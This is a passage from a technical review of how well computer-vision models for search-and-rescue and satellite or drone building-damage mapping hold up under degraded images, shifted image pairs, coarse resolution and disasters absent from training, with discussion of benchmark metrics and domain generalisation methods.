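A detector can fail by putting a box in the wrong place, which an operator may notice, or by producing no box at all. Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured how closely the boxes a detector still produced on degraded images matched those it produced on the clean versions. For YOLOv11 on SARD, this score stayed between 0.78 and 0.98 (1 is a perfect match) across all conditions, while recall ranged from 89% to zero. The detector mostly failed by losing boxes rather than misplacing them. The main exception was motion blur on HERIDAL, where the few remaining boxes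 did move.

This is a silent failure, because the detector returns the same empty result whether nobody is in the frame or it has missed someone. Suppose that one frame in ten contains a person and that the detector raises no false alarms. In clear daylight, with a recall of 89%, an empty result lowers the chance that someone is in the frame from 10% to 1.2%. In heavy dust, with a recall of 6%, it lowers the chance only to 9.5%, and in deep dusk the chance stays at 10%. An empty result in heavy dust or deep dusk therefore gives a crew almost no reason to rule out the area.

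Human review does not solve this, because a missed detection leaves the reviewer nothing to check. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend measuring ambient light on the aircraft and warning the operator when it drops below the level at which the detector works. They also suggest thermal cameras for night searches.

### Buildings moved to new surroundings

Guo and colleagues tested whether models miss damaged houses because they classify each house by the condition of neighbouring houses. This shortcut works on most streets because damage tends to cluster.

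They first sorted the 53,850 labelled buildings in xBD's test set by how well each agrees with the other buildings within 64 pixels, or about 30 metres.

| Group | Definition | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Concordant | At least 75% of neighbours have the same damage level | 43,056 |
| Isolated damaged | Damaged, with fewer than 25% of neighbours damaged | 704 |
| Isolated intact | Intact, with at least 75% of neighbours damaged | 544 |
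| Level-discordant | Damaged among other damaged buildings, but fewer than 25% of neighbours share its level | 694 |
| Mixed | None of the above | 2,216 |
| No neighbours | No other building within range | 6,636 |

Buildings whose damage level clearly differs from that of their surroundings (isolated damaged, isolated intact and level-discordant) make up 3.6% of the total, so a model could misclassify all of them and still be 96% accurate.

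Guo and colleagues tested nine models, including the winner of the xView2 challenge and a network that passes information between neighbouring buildings. All nine were 94–96% accurate on concordant buildings. They detected 50–68% of isolated damaged buildings, even when any damage level counted as a detection, and correctly labelled 57–78% of isolated intact buildings. Models that did better on one of these two groups tended to do worse on the other. The xView2 winner had the best macro F1, 0.822, but ranked fifth on the average of the two isolated-building rates.

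How much this matters depends on the disaster. Excluding floods, 10% of the damaged buildings in xBD stand in mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes. If a hypothetical model detects 60% of damaged buildings in such surroundings and 95% of the others, its overall recall is about 92% with the xBD share and 80% with the İslahiye share.

Isolated damage might be harder to see, so these scores do not prove that the neighbours cause the errors. To address this, Guo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they pasted 500 damaged buildings from damaged streets, each with a 4-pixel rim, onto vacant ground among intact buildings in another image. They did the reverse with 500 intact buildings. The building's own pixels were unchanged in both the before and after images. Results are available for seven of the nine models and exclude floods, because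 the labelling rules for floods take surrounding water into account.

| After the move (non-flood events) | Range over seven models |
|---|---|
| Damaged buildings among intact ones, still classified as damaged | 11–23% |
| Intact buildings among heavily damaged ones, now classified as damaged | 73–87% |
| Sites among heavily damaged buildings with the pasted building removed, still given a damage level | 56–89% |

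Pasting can leave a visible edge that might disturb a model, but such an edge is unlikely to explain errors that go in opposite directions depending on the neighbours. The last row also shows that most of these models would report damage at a spot with no building if the buildings around it were in ruins.

The neighbourhood only partly explains why classifiers miss isolated destroyed buildings. Guo and colleagues also trained a classifier that sees only the building and its 4-pixel rim. Moving a building hardly affected this classifier's predictions, and it still classified about 90% of the moved damaged buildings correctly. Yet it missed 38–46% of real isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings on destroyed streets. Real isolated damage is rare in the training data and may look different from the spread-out rubble of a flattened district.

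### Synthetic composites and a two-expert plug-in

*xFBD* (Melamed, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses composite images made from xBD's pictures of the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia. Each "after" image is a scene from before the disaster with a single damaged building blended in. The "before" image shows the same place on another date, so the pair also has ordinary differences in light. The dataset has 8,027 such pairs, but Cioppa and colleagues point out that only one shows minor damage, so it tests almost only severe damage.

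Melamed and colleagues tested the substitute "before" image separately by pairing it with the real "after" images. This lowered the F1 score of xView2's fourth-placed network for destroyed buildings from 0.77 to 0.70. On the composites, the same network scored 0.07, and none of the top five entries exceeded 0.11. With one damaged building per image, a few false alarms can lower F1, but recall was also low. Guo and colleagues report it for seven models, which detected 1–6% of the pasted buildings.

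To fix this, Melamed and colleagues trained the network on composites, and it began to detect real isolated damage as well. Its F1 score rose from zero to 0.51 for major damage and 0.19 for destroyed buildings. The test used 45 damaged buildings, all from Palu, which the researchers had selected by hand.

Guo and colleagues tried the same idea with a different network and tested it on all 704 isolated damaged buildings. The retrained network detected 88% of the composites, but it had mostly learned to recognise composites. On real buildings, its detection rate for isolated damaged buildings rose by 2.3 percentage points, while the share of isolated intact buildings it classified correctly fell by 2.8 points, and its macro F1 fell from 0.785 to 0.773. The larger test deserves more weight, though it is not an exact replication because it used a different network.

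Their own remedy leaves the existing model alone and adds two small classifiers, which they call experts:

- The tight-crop expert sees the building and its 4-pixel rim, with everything else blacked out.
- The swap-trained expert sees some of the surroundings, but for half of its training examples the software replaced those surroundings with the ones around another building from the same disaster and kept the label. Neighbours therefore became a poor guide to the answer. Buildings that disagree with their neighbours also appeared five times as often in its training.

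For each damage level, the software multiplies the probabilities from the existing model and the two experts, then picks the level with the largest product. Suppose the existing model gives a collapsed house on an intact street a 30% chance of being damaged, while the tight-crop expert gives 90% and the swap-trained expert 60%. The product is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.162 for damaged and 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.028 for intact, so the software labels the house damaged. A single expert can change the existing model's answer if it assigns a high enough probability to another level, but the answer stays the same when all three favor the same level.

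With the plug-in, the models classified 27–44% of intact buildings moved into ruins as damaged, down from 73–87%. They still classified 42–54% of damaged buildings moved among intact ones as damaged, up from 11–23%. Macro F1 rose by 0.003 to 0.021 for all nine models. Combining any three models tends to improve accuracy, so Guo and colleagues also tried two ordinary classifiers in place of the experts. These raised macro F1 just as much but barely improved results for isolated buildings, which shows that the gain on those buildings comes from the experts' design.

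The gains were smaller on real buildings than on moved ones. The plug-in removed 8–18% of the errors on isolated buildings, mainly by reducing how often intact ones were labeled as damaged. Every model still missed more than a third of the isolated damaged buildings, and three models missed slightly more of them than before. The plug-in also has to be switched off for floods, where it lowered the macro F1 of five models. With radar images from after the event, it reduced false alarms, but the detection rate for isolated damage stayed at about 10%.

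None of the three models tested were trained on data from İslahiye. They detected between 1% and 32% of destroyed buildings there without the plug-in, and between 32% and 42% with it. On the snowy outskirts, the plug-in reduced the number of intact buildings that one model classified as damaged from 11 of 38 to two. The original errors apparently occurred because snow had changed the buildings' surroundings.

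### Shifted images

Comparing images from before and after a disaster works only if each building is in the same place in both. Goudemant and Francesconi (2026) tested the effect of misalignment in *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites*. They were interested in satellites that would analyse their own images in orbit, where precise alignment is difficult. They shifted only the after image, kept the labels aligned with the before image, and scored every shift on the same part of the scene.

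Models trained on aligned pairs lost most of their accuracy once the before and after images were offset by a few tens of pixels, roughly the width of a building. They still located buildings fairly well, because their boxes depend mainly on the before image, but their damage levels became unreliable. This error is also easy to miss, because the map still shows houses in the right places and only their damage colours are wrong.

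A follow-up, *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Francesconi and colleagues, 2026), compared three defences against misalignment between the before and after images. The first trains the network with random shifts of up to 150 pixels. The second adds cross-attention, which lets the network search the whole after image for features that match each point in the before image. The third estimates the shift and moves the after image's features back before comparing them. The scores are mAP for finding each building and assigning the right damage level.

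| Defence | No shift | 400-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random shifts in training | 0.566 | 0.266 |
| The same, with cross-attention | 0.565 | 0.430 |
| The same, with explicit alignment | 0.578 | 0.494 |

At half a metre per pixel, 400 pixels is 200 metres, far more than the 5 metres that Guo and colleagues corrected in İslahiye. Explicit alignment still worked well beyond the shifts used in training. However, the test favours this method because the researchers moved the whole image by one fixed amount, which is what the method estimates. Goudemant and colleagues have not tested rotation, changes of scale or pairs from different sensors. A single correction also could not align a scene in which tall buildings lean away from the camera and low ones do not.

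### Coarser images

Gupta and colleagues restricted xBD to images finer than 0.8 metres per pixel because the differences between damage levels are often minute. In *AB2CD*, Nitsche, Mukkavilli and colleagues (2023) measured how much detail a trained model needs. They tested a network of the type that won xView2, without retraining it, on images coarsened in steps from 0.5 to 10 metres per pixel. At 2 metres, it still separated damaged from intact buildings with an F1 score of 0.73. Most of the drop in score came between 2 and 4 metres, and the score was close to zero beyond 4 metres. They conclude that separating damaged from intact buildings requires images finer than about 3 metres per pixel, and that grading the damage requires 1 metre or better.

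They also coarsened the before and after images separately, in all 49 combinations. Telling damaged from intact depended almost entirely on the after image, so coarsening the before image did little harm, but grading the damage required detail in both.

The 3-metre limit is partly due to the model. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues (2025) trained networks from the start on free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites, at 10 metres per pixel. They used xBD's labels, merged into two classes, damaged and intact. On new images from disasters in the training set, their damage score (the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for intact and damaged) was 0.83 overall and 0.96 for a wildfire in Santa Rosa, California. Nitsche and colleagues' network had failed completely at that resolution. The comparison is not exact, because the Sentinel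 data also include radar and bands outside the visible range. Still, it suggests that much of the earlier failure came from the mismatch between sharp training images and coarse test images.

Some of the limit is physical, because coarse images can be good enough to show a burnt suburb but useless for finding one collapsed house. Dietrich and colleagues scored zero on the 2017 earthquake in Mexico, where the damaged buildings were small and scattered through a dense city. Human interpreters could not see the damage at 10-metre resolution either.

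### What simulation leaves out

A real night flood combines darkness, rain, glare and muddy water, but AegisBench applies each one separately. Performance under combined conditions is hard to predict from separate results, because a detector can handle each condition alone and still fail when two occur together. Suppose the contrast between a person and the ground is 12 times the camera's noise, and a detector needs a ratio of at least 2. Smoke that halves the contrast leaves a ratio of 6, and dusk that cuts it to a quarter leaves 3, so the detector finds the person in either case. Smoke and dusk together leave a ratio of 1.5, and the detector misses the person.

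Another weakness is that Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not fit their simulated severities to measurements from real incidents, although they state them in physical units where they can. The recall of 30–39% in simulated smoke therefore can't be used to predict recall at a particular fire unless someone has measured how much light gets through that fire's smoke.

Simulating one condition also leaves everything else unchanged. The people in a hazy SARD image are still actors in the poses they took in clear weather, and none of them is half buried or clinging to a roof. A building that Guo and colleagues moved to another street still comes from a disaster that supplied training images, so its roof and rubble are similar to those the model was trained on. Image filters cannot change it into a different type of building, such as a brick house in Nepal.

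## Tests on disasters absent from training

Researchers train a model on some disasters and test it on others to measure its accuracy when the place, hazard and buildings all differ from those in the training data. This held-out disaster test cannot isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy, but its results are much closer than a simulation's to what an emergency team would get from the model in a new disaster.

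### Random splits and splits by event

xBD began as 66 large satellite images, from which its makers selected about 11,000 pairs of square patches, each roughly 500 metres wide. Dietrich and colleagues describe how the xView2 organisers then divided the patches from ten disasters at random: 80% for training, 10% for a test set and 10% for a second test set called the holdout. Patches from the other nine disasters were for training only.

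Suppose the patches cover a burned town without gaps, and a random 80% of them are used for training. A typical test patch has four neighbours, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Nearly every test patch therefore borders a training patch with the same roofs, sunlight and camera, and often with damage that continues across the shared edge. A model can do well on such a test by learning what that town looked like after the fire.

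Splitting by event puts all patches from a disaster in either the training set or the test set. Wang and colleagues justify this split by arguing that images of different events often can't be treated as independent draws from a single distribution, though images of one event can. They also varied the difficulty of the tests by removing every tornado from training before testing on the Joplin tornado, but keeping other wildfires and volcanic eruptions in training for the tests on the Santa Rosa wildfire and the Lower Puna eruption.

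Splitting the data by disaster name can still put the same disaster in both the training and test sets. Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan (2024), in *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset*, mapped the patches and found that xBD's "SoCal fire" and "Woolsey fire" are the same fire, which burned near Los Angeles in November 2018. They kept such overlapping or neighbouring events together when splitting the data and retrained one of the networks from the winning xView2 entry. On unseen disasters, its F1 scores fell by only a few points for intact and destroyed buildings, but by roughly 20% for minor damage and roughly 50% for major damage. A much simpler version of the network lost about as much, so the winner's elaborate tuning did not cause the drop.

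The random split is still in use. *Beyond Static Semantics* (November 2026) reports xView2 results on it but notes that they do not measure strict generalisation across disasters. Contests have changed faster. In *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) list eight related competitions since 2019, five of which ended with a test on events or areas absent from training.

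### Two results from 2020

The argument over how much accuracy models keep on a new disaster goes back to two 2020 papers, both using the xBD dataset, that seem to conflict.

Benson and Ecker (2020), in *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, argued that the usual tests overstate real performance. They measured this with the competition's own score, which runs from 0 to 1:

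xView2 score = 0.3 × localisation F1 + 0.7 × damage F1.

Localisation F1 measures how well a model separates building pixels from background. Damage F1 is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four damage levels, computed only on true building pixels.

They tested two networks: a fairly standard one built on ResNet50, and Dual-HRNet, which had come fifth in xView2. Their first split, taken from Gupta and Shah's *RescueNet* (2020), uses the disasters in xBD's first release for training and those added later for testing, which withholds almost half the data from training. Their second split withholds only two or three disasters at a time and averages the results over three rounds.

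| Network | Disasters withheld | Score on familiar disasters | Score on new disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Almost half the data | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Dual-HRNet | Almost half the data | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| ResNet50 | Two or three at a time | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Dual-HRNet | Two or three at a time | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Most of the loss was in grading damage. In the first row of the table, localisation F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.77, while damage F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.30. The gap shrank when the networks were trained on more disasters. Benson and Ecker also concluded that a network's score on familiar disasters does not predict its score on new ones, because two networks that scored about the same on familiar disasters scored very differently on new ones. Two networks are weak evidence for this, but the results of a much larger contest have since suggested the same. The true gap may be slightly wider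 than the table suggests, because the Woolsey fire was among the "new" disasters but was also in the training data under another name.

Valentijn, Margutti and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Multi-Hazard and Spatial Transferability of a CNN for Automated Building Damage Assessment*. Three of the four researchers worked at 510, an initiative of the Netherlands Red Cross. The team wanted to know whether a model could help before anyone had labelled a building in the new disaster. They used 175,289 buildings from 13 disasters and gave the model each building's footprint, so it only had to grade damage.

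First they trained a separate model for each disaster and tested it on that same disaster. Even with local labels, macro F1 ranged from 0.33 for the Sunda tsunami to 1.00 for a volcanic eruption in Guatemala, where the test set had only about 50 buildings, of which about three were damaged. The type of hazard, the region and the satellite's viewing angle did not explain the differences.

Then they withheld two disasters entirely, one that had scored well with local training and one that had scored badly.

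| Test disaster | Macro F1, trained on the disaster itself | Best macro F1, trained only on others | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joplin tornado | 0.787 | 0.733 | 93% |
| Nepal flooding | 0.482 | 0.258 | 53% |

The claim that a model can be useful without local labels is based on the Joplin result, for which the model was trained on two other tornadoes and two hurricanes. The result is good, but macro F1 obscures a drop in recall for destroyed buildings, from 91% to 70%, that a rescue team would notice.

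The 53% result for Nepal overstates how well the best model detected damage. That model, trained on floods in the American Midwest, found none of the buildings with minor damage, none of the destroyed ones and 21% of those with major damage. Nobody could have known in advance that the Midwest was the best training set. Valentijn and colleagues recommend training on all past disasters with the same type of damage, which for Nepal gave a macro F1 of 0.217, compared with about 0.213 for labelling every building intact.

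The two papers are compatible because they measure different things. Benson and Ecker averaged over several disasters, and their scores for familiar and new disasters come from different places, so the gap between them also includes any difference in how hard those places are to map. Valentijn and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by scoring the same buildings with and without local training, but did so for only two disasters. Even if the average loss is sizeable, a model can still do well on a disaster like Joplin, where the training data included closely similar events. A score can also fall and still be high enough to be useful. Neither paper offers a way to tell beforehand whether the next disaster will resemble Joplin or Nepal. Valentijn and colleagues call the cause of the difference an open question and advise checking at least part of the output by hand.

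### Known and unknown disasters in xBD-S12

Newer architectures still score lower on disasters absent from training. For xBD-S12 (November 2025), the dataset of Sentinel images with xBD labels, Dietrich and colleagues trained eight models twice, once on the random xView2 split and once on a split by event. Their overall score uses the xView2 formula with two damage classes instead of four. The table shows five of the models. The other three, all variants of the U-Net (a standard convolutional network that assigns a class to each pixel), scored 0.69 on disasters absent from training.

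| Model | Overall, known disasters | Overall, unknown disasters | Damage F1, known | Damage F1, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, two-step | 0.761 | 0.710 | 0.831 | 0.799 |
| Simplified xView2 winner | 0.760 | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.796 |
| ChangeMamba | 0.800 | 0.655 | 0.863 | 0.780 |
| DisasterAdaptiveNet | 0.734 | 0.636 | 0.792 | 0.756 |
| ChangeOS | 0.718 | 0.589 | 0.816 | 0.656 |

ChangeMamba, one of the more complex designs, ranked first on disasters included in training and sixth on those absent from it. Dietrich and colleagues suspect that it memorised features of particular events and places, and that the simpler U-Net had less capacity to do so. Two geospatial foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of satellite data, also lost more performance than the U-Net on new disasters.

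The last two columns, however, show that ChangeMamba lost its lead mainly because it became worse at finding buildings, where its F1 fell from 0.651 to 0.362. Its damage F1 on unknown disasters was only 0.019 below the best model's, so an agency that already has building footprints would see a much smaller difference between the two models.

The averages also cover very different disasters. These are the damage scores of the two-step U-Net on each of the five events withheld from it:

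| Unknown disaster | Damage F1 |
|---|---|
| Santa Rosa wildfire | 0.833 |
| Guatemala eruption | 0.830 |
| Nepal flooding | 0.690 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 0.385 |
| Sunda tsunami | 0.249 |

The overall figure of 0.799 pools all building pixels, so places with many building pixels dominate it. The plain average of the five disasters' scores is 0.60. If these disasters were a random sample of future ones, the 95% margin of error on that average would be about 0.33 either way. Thousands of test buildings do little to narrow that margin, because the relevant sample size is five disasters.

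The U-Net's score rose for one disaster, the Guatemala eruption, from 0.665 with the event in training to 0.830 without it. The random split had left only five Guatemalan patches for testing, all difficult, with small buildings at the edge of lava flows. Comparing the two splits therefore gives only a rough idea of how much an unfamiliar disaster lowers the score.

### Eight models on drone images

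Drone images show far more detail than satellite images, but results on unseen disasters are still modest. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, compared eight models on CRASAR-U-DROIDs, a dataset of 21,716 labelled buildings in 52 orthomosaics (map-aligned images, each stitched from many aerial photographs). The models were trained on images from four hurricanes, a volcanic eruption and the collapse of a block of flats in Florida, then tested on 4,092 buildings from two other hurricanes, a wildfire and a tornado outbreak. The test therefore included two types of hazard, wildfire and tornado, that were absent from training.

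| Model | Macro F1 on unseen disasters |
|---|---|
| U-Net with attention | 0.554 |
| Plain U-Net | 0.531 |
| ResNet101 with DeepLabV3+ | 0.493 |
| ResNet101 with PSPNet | 0.377 |
| Pretrained transformer with UperNet | 0.372 |
| Transformer with UperNet | 0.309 |
| Random guessing | 0.175 |
| Pretrained transformer with Segmenter | 0.174 |
| Transformer with Segmenter | 0.119 |

The transformers in the table are large networks of a newer type than the U-Net. Pretraining them on satellite images helped, but both pretrained versions still scored well below a plain U-Net, and one did no better than random guessing. These results are weak evidence about transformers in general, because Manzini and colleagues stopped training every model after 36 hours, and a score at or below chance suggests that a network had not learned the task. The table has no matching scores on familiar disasters, so readers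 can't tell whether the transformers learned the task poorly or failed to apply what they learned to new disasters. The results do support the team's choice of the U-Net with attention, which they later used after two hurricanes in 2024.

### The 2026 BRIGHT Challenge

The largest recent test is the BRIGHT Challenge, which Chen and colleagues organised in spring 2026. Entrants received an optical image from before each disaster and a radar image from after it, and had to outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. In the first phase, the hidden test images came from the same disasters as the training data. In the final phase, 46 teams worked on images of two 2025 disasters that were absent from training, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

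Every team ranked in both phases scored lower in the second. The leader of the first phase fell from a mean average precision of 0.513 to 0.069, and the eventual winner won with 0.182. These values look low beside F1 scores because the metric requires closely matching outlines. The rank correlation between the two phases was 0.35, where 1 would mean an identical order. These results support Benson and Ecker's suspicion about scores on familiar disasters, with far more models than the two they tested.

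Some of the drop is unrelated to new disasters. During the first phase, teams could submit up to 20 times a day against the same hidden labels, and Chen and colleagues accept that this led to some overfitting. But the organisers' baseline, trained with default settings, also fell, from 0.184 to 0.021, so overfitting to the leaderboard cannot explain the whole drop. The second-placed team had anticipated the problem. Its score fell from 0.267 to 0.148 when it withheld an event from its own validation data.

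On familiar disasters, "damaged" was the hardest of the three labels to predict, but on the new ones it was the easiest for all the leading teams. Most buildings in both test areas were damaged or destroyed, and Chen and colleagues attribute the change largely to this label shift.

### Problems with a single score

The xView2 score makes models easy to rank, but two models with the same score can differ greatly in usefulness. In this invented example, both models have a localisation F1 of 0.85.

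| F1 by damage level | None | Minor | Major | Destroyed | Damage F1 | xView2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

A team searching for survivors in collapsed houses should choose A, while an insurer with thousands of claims for missing roof tiles might prefer B, but neither could tell this from the score.

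The harmonic mean can also give a useful model a score of zero. In Valentijn and colleagues' test on the Palu tsunami, the model correctly labelled 98% of intact buildings and 82% of destroyed ones. Its macro F1 was 0.70, but its harmonic F1 was zero because it missed every building with major damage, a class that made up only 1.8% of the test set. An overall score can instead make a model look better than it is at assessing damage. On the Mexico earthquake, the xBD-S12 model had a damage score of zero but an overall score of 0.194 because it could find buildings.

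Another weakness of xView2 is that it scores entries by pixel, although relief teams count houses. A model that merges a row of destroyed houses into one shape therefore loses very little of its score. Melamed and colleagues rescored the top five entries by building, counting a building as found only if the predicted outline matched it reasonably well. Localisation F1 was between 0.40 and 0.45, compared with 0.86 per pixel for the winning entry. F1 for destroyed buildings was between 0.33 and 0.40, compared with 0.87 per pixel for the winner.

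Cioppa and colleagues argue generally against ranking models by a single score, because when a whole field optimises one score, its methods become similar and their results end up close together. They cite a recent earthquake-mapping contest whose organisers recognised the top four entries, partly because the results were so close. F1 also ignores intact buildings that a model correctly labels as intact, and it changes with the share of damaged buildings.

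A simple average of precision across disasters can misstate the share of flagged buildings that are damaged. Suppose a model flags 10 buildings in a town hit by one disaster, 9 of them correctly, and 1,000 in a town of the same size hit by another, 500 of them correctly. The mean of the two precisions is 70%, but only 509 of the 1,010 flagged buildings, or about 50%, are damaged. Cioppa and colleagues recommend weighting each disaster's precision by the number of buildings flagged, which gives the 50% figure.

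They propose reporting several scores, comparing methods by rank and checking whether the ranking is stable, and letting the people who will use the map decide which errors matter most. This makes it harder to name a best method, but that seems a minor drawback for an agency choosing a tool, since models A and B above would no longer look the same.

### Sealed tests

Better scores do not help if developers have tuned their models to the test. Keeping the test labels secret only partly prevents this, because every reported score reveals a little about them. Cioppa and colleagues cite the ARC Prize, a general AI competition. Its organisers had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

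A confidential test set does not necessarily test models on new disasters. The xView2 organisers kept their holdout set confidential throughout the competition, but its images came from the same ten disasters as the training set.

Cioppa and colleagues favour a test in which developers freeze their systems before a set date and an independent party runs all of them on images that none of the developers has seen. The organisers then publish the images, labels and code so that anyone can check the result. After that, the test cannot be reliably reused, because later models may train on it. Keeping the images private permanently avoids this problem, but outsiders then have to trust whoever ran the test, and someone has to pay for labels that nobody else will ever use. Cioppa and colleagues suggest publication for scientific contests and permanent secrecy when a government agency is choosing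 a supplier.

The BRIGHT Challenge tested models on new disasters with hidden labels, but teams had the test images for a week and could submit up to ten times. The winning team retrained its model on those images, using the model's most confident predictions as labels. This was legitimate, since an emergency team could do the same, but the result does not show how well the model would have done without retraining. Developers could run a stricter test with little effort by depositing their models now and evaluating them on future disasters, because images of those disasters cannot have been used in training.

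### What held-out tests leave out

Even a held-out test on a new disaster usually has cleaner data than a real emergency, partly because the building footprints line up better with the imagery. Manzini and colleagues scored their best drone model with manually aligned footprints and again with uncorrected ones, and macro F1 fell only from 0.554 to 0.524. When they used the system after real hurricanes, misaligned footprints reduced its performance by at least 39.1% until someone adjusted them by hand.

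The images are also better than those a response team can count on. xBD's makers picked the patches they considered relevant. For xBD-S12, Dietrich and colleagues looked for Sentinel images with little cloud and chose post-event images that clearly showed the disaster's effects. Valentijn and colleagues expect automatic maps to be most useful between one and seven days after a disaster, but the median post-event image in the xBD data they used was taken 12 days after the disaster began. A good score on such images is therefore only indirect evidence about performance in the first week.

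The labels usually come from the same images that the model is given. Damage under an intact roof doesn't show in these images, so when the annotator and the model both classify a house damaged this way as intact, the wrong answer is scored as correct. Labeling mistakes can also cause a correct answer to be scored as an error. Valentijn and colleagues found a house in Joplin that the annotators had labeled undamaged and the model had classified as destroyed, and the photograph showed that the model was right.

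## Trials of methods applied before a disaster

In the first hours after an earthquake, a response team may have no usable image of the damage, let alone labels. Researchers have tried to prepare models that work on a new event without any data from it, which they call domain generalisation. They have changed the training objective, added artificial images, redesigned networks, and used radar or large models built for other purposes. Each method comes in several versions, and a team has to choose one without labels from the new event. Several of the largest published gains shrink under that restriction.

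### Other things to minimise

Suppose the training data come from several past disasters, and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are a model's average losses on each disaster. *From Approximation to Emergence* and *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* describe the main alternatives to ordinary training.

| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Average of *R*₁, *R*₂, … |
| Worst-group training (group DRO) | Largest of *R*₁, *R*₂, … |
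| Risk extrapolation | Average + *c* × variance of *R*₁, *R*₂, … |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Average + *c* × sum of (∂*R*ᵢ/∂*w*)² at *w* = 1 |
| CORAL | Average + *c* × squared differences between the disasters' feature means and covariances |

The constant *c* sets the strength of the penalty.

Worst-group training puts more weight on whichever disaster currently has the highest loss. As an invented example, suppose model A gets 4% of buildings wrong in a past wildfire, 26% in a flood and 9% in a tornado, while model B gets 12%, 18% and 15% wrong. Ordinary training favours A because its average error is 13%, against 15% for B, but worst-group training favours B because its highest error is 18%, against 26% for A. If the new event is a mixture of the three past ones, B's error cannot exceed 18%.

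That guarantee covers only mixtures, as *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) explains. An earthquake is not a mixture of wildfire, flood and tornado, so B could do worse than A on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that very small groups give noisy estimates of loss, which matters for xBD because some of its disasters have only a handful of damaged buildings. If a disaster has the highest loss because its annotators made mistakes, training will concentrate on fitting those mistakes.

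Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to stop a model from relying on shortcuts. For example, scorched ground predicts destroyed houses after wildfires but not after tornadoes, so a final layer fitted to wildfires would rely on it and one fitted to tornadoes would not. IRM trains the model to use features for which the same final layer is best for every past disaster. This is too hard to solve exactly, so the usual version multiplies the model's outputs by a number *w* and adds a penalty for any disaster where moving *w* away from 1 would reduce the loss. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that this approximation does not reliably produce the intended invariance and can leave a model dependent on shortcuts. Even an exact version could not detect a shortcut that held in every past disaster.

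CORAL makes the average features, and the way they vary together, similar across past disasters. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) uses it as the standard example of feature matching. CORAL has the same weakness described earlier for aligning source with target, because events with different damage shares ought to have different average features.

### How far they beat ordinary training

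*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) ran the same tests on nine algorithms across seven image collections. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. The paper also argues that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings, because users cannot tune those settings on a target they have not seen.

Newer methods perform slightly better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies across four collections on kinds of image not seen in training.

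| Method | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 52.2% |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 58.1% |
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 59.8% |
| Fishr | ResNet-50 | 60.8% |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 61.9% |
| Ordinary training | DeiT-S/16, a newer design | 61.9% |

Changing the network helped as much as the best new objective. However, the newer network did worse on one collection, wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where accuracy fell from 47.2% to 42.0%. That collection is arguably the most similar to satellite images of an unfamiliar town.

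Differences of a point or two are hard to trust. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the same paper reports 83.8% for ordinary training, while *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports 85.5%. That 1.7-point gap is larger than CORAL's lead over ordinary training in the second paper, where CORAL scores 86.2% and worst-group training scores 84.4%.

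Gains can also disappear when researchers train the whole network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduces a method that outperformed other recent methods on PACS by 2.1 points when most of the network was frozen. When the whole network was trained and photographs were held out for testing, the method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM. Photographs are an easy case because the network was also pretrained on photographs, and the paper does not extend the result to the harder styles.

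In the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several signals, such as video with sound, and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. The gain was larger for faults in electric motors, where the best method reached 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. However, it is hard to know which method to use. MBCD, the best method on kitchen videos with sound, came last on the motors, slightly below ordinary training.

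None of these collections contains disaster images. *FairRSFM* (2026) includes worst-group training in a comparison of satellite models, but it groups the images by ecosystem type rather than by disaster. Well-tuned ordinary training is therefore the sensible default for damage mapping. Chen and colleagues, in their report on the BRIGHT Challenge, recommend choosing between methods by training on all past events but one and testing on the one left out. This is also the easiest way to find out whether any of these training objectives improves damage mapping.

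### Augmentation

Augmentation alters training images but keeps their labels, so that the model trains on more varied images. Flips, rotations and random crops are routine. Augmentation can reproduce changes that a programmer can specify, such as the darkened images and shifted pairs in the controlled experiments, but not unfamiliar types of building.

Kshirsagar and colleagues tried a method they call Fusion Augmentation, which adds channels that emphasise edges to the usual red, green and blue, on the theory that broken outlines distinguish major from minor damage. They report a 7.1% improvement in overall F1. Their reported gains for three unseen locations come from combining the method with adaptation to those locations, so they do not isolate the effect of the edge channels.

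### Synthetic disasters

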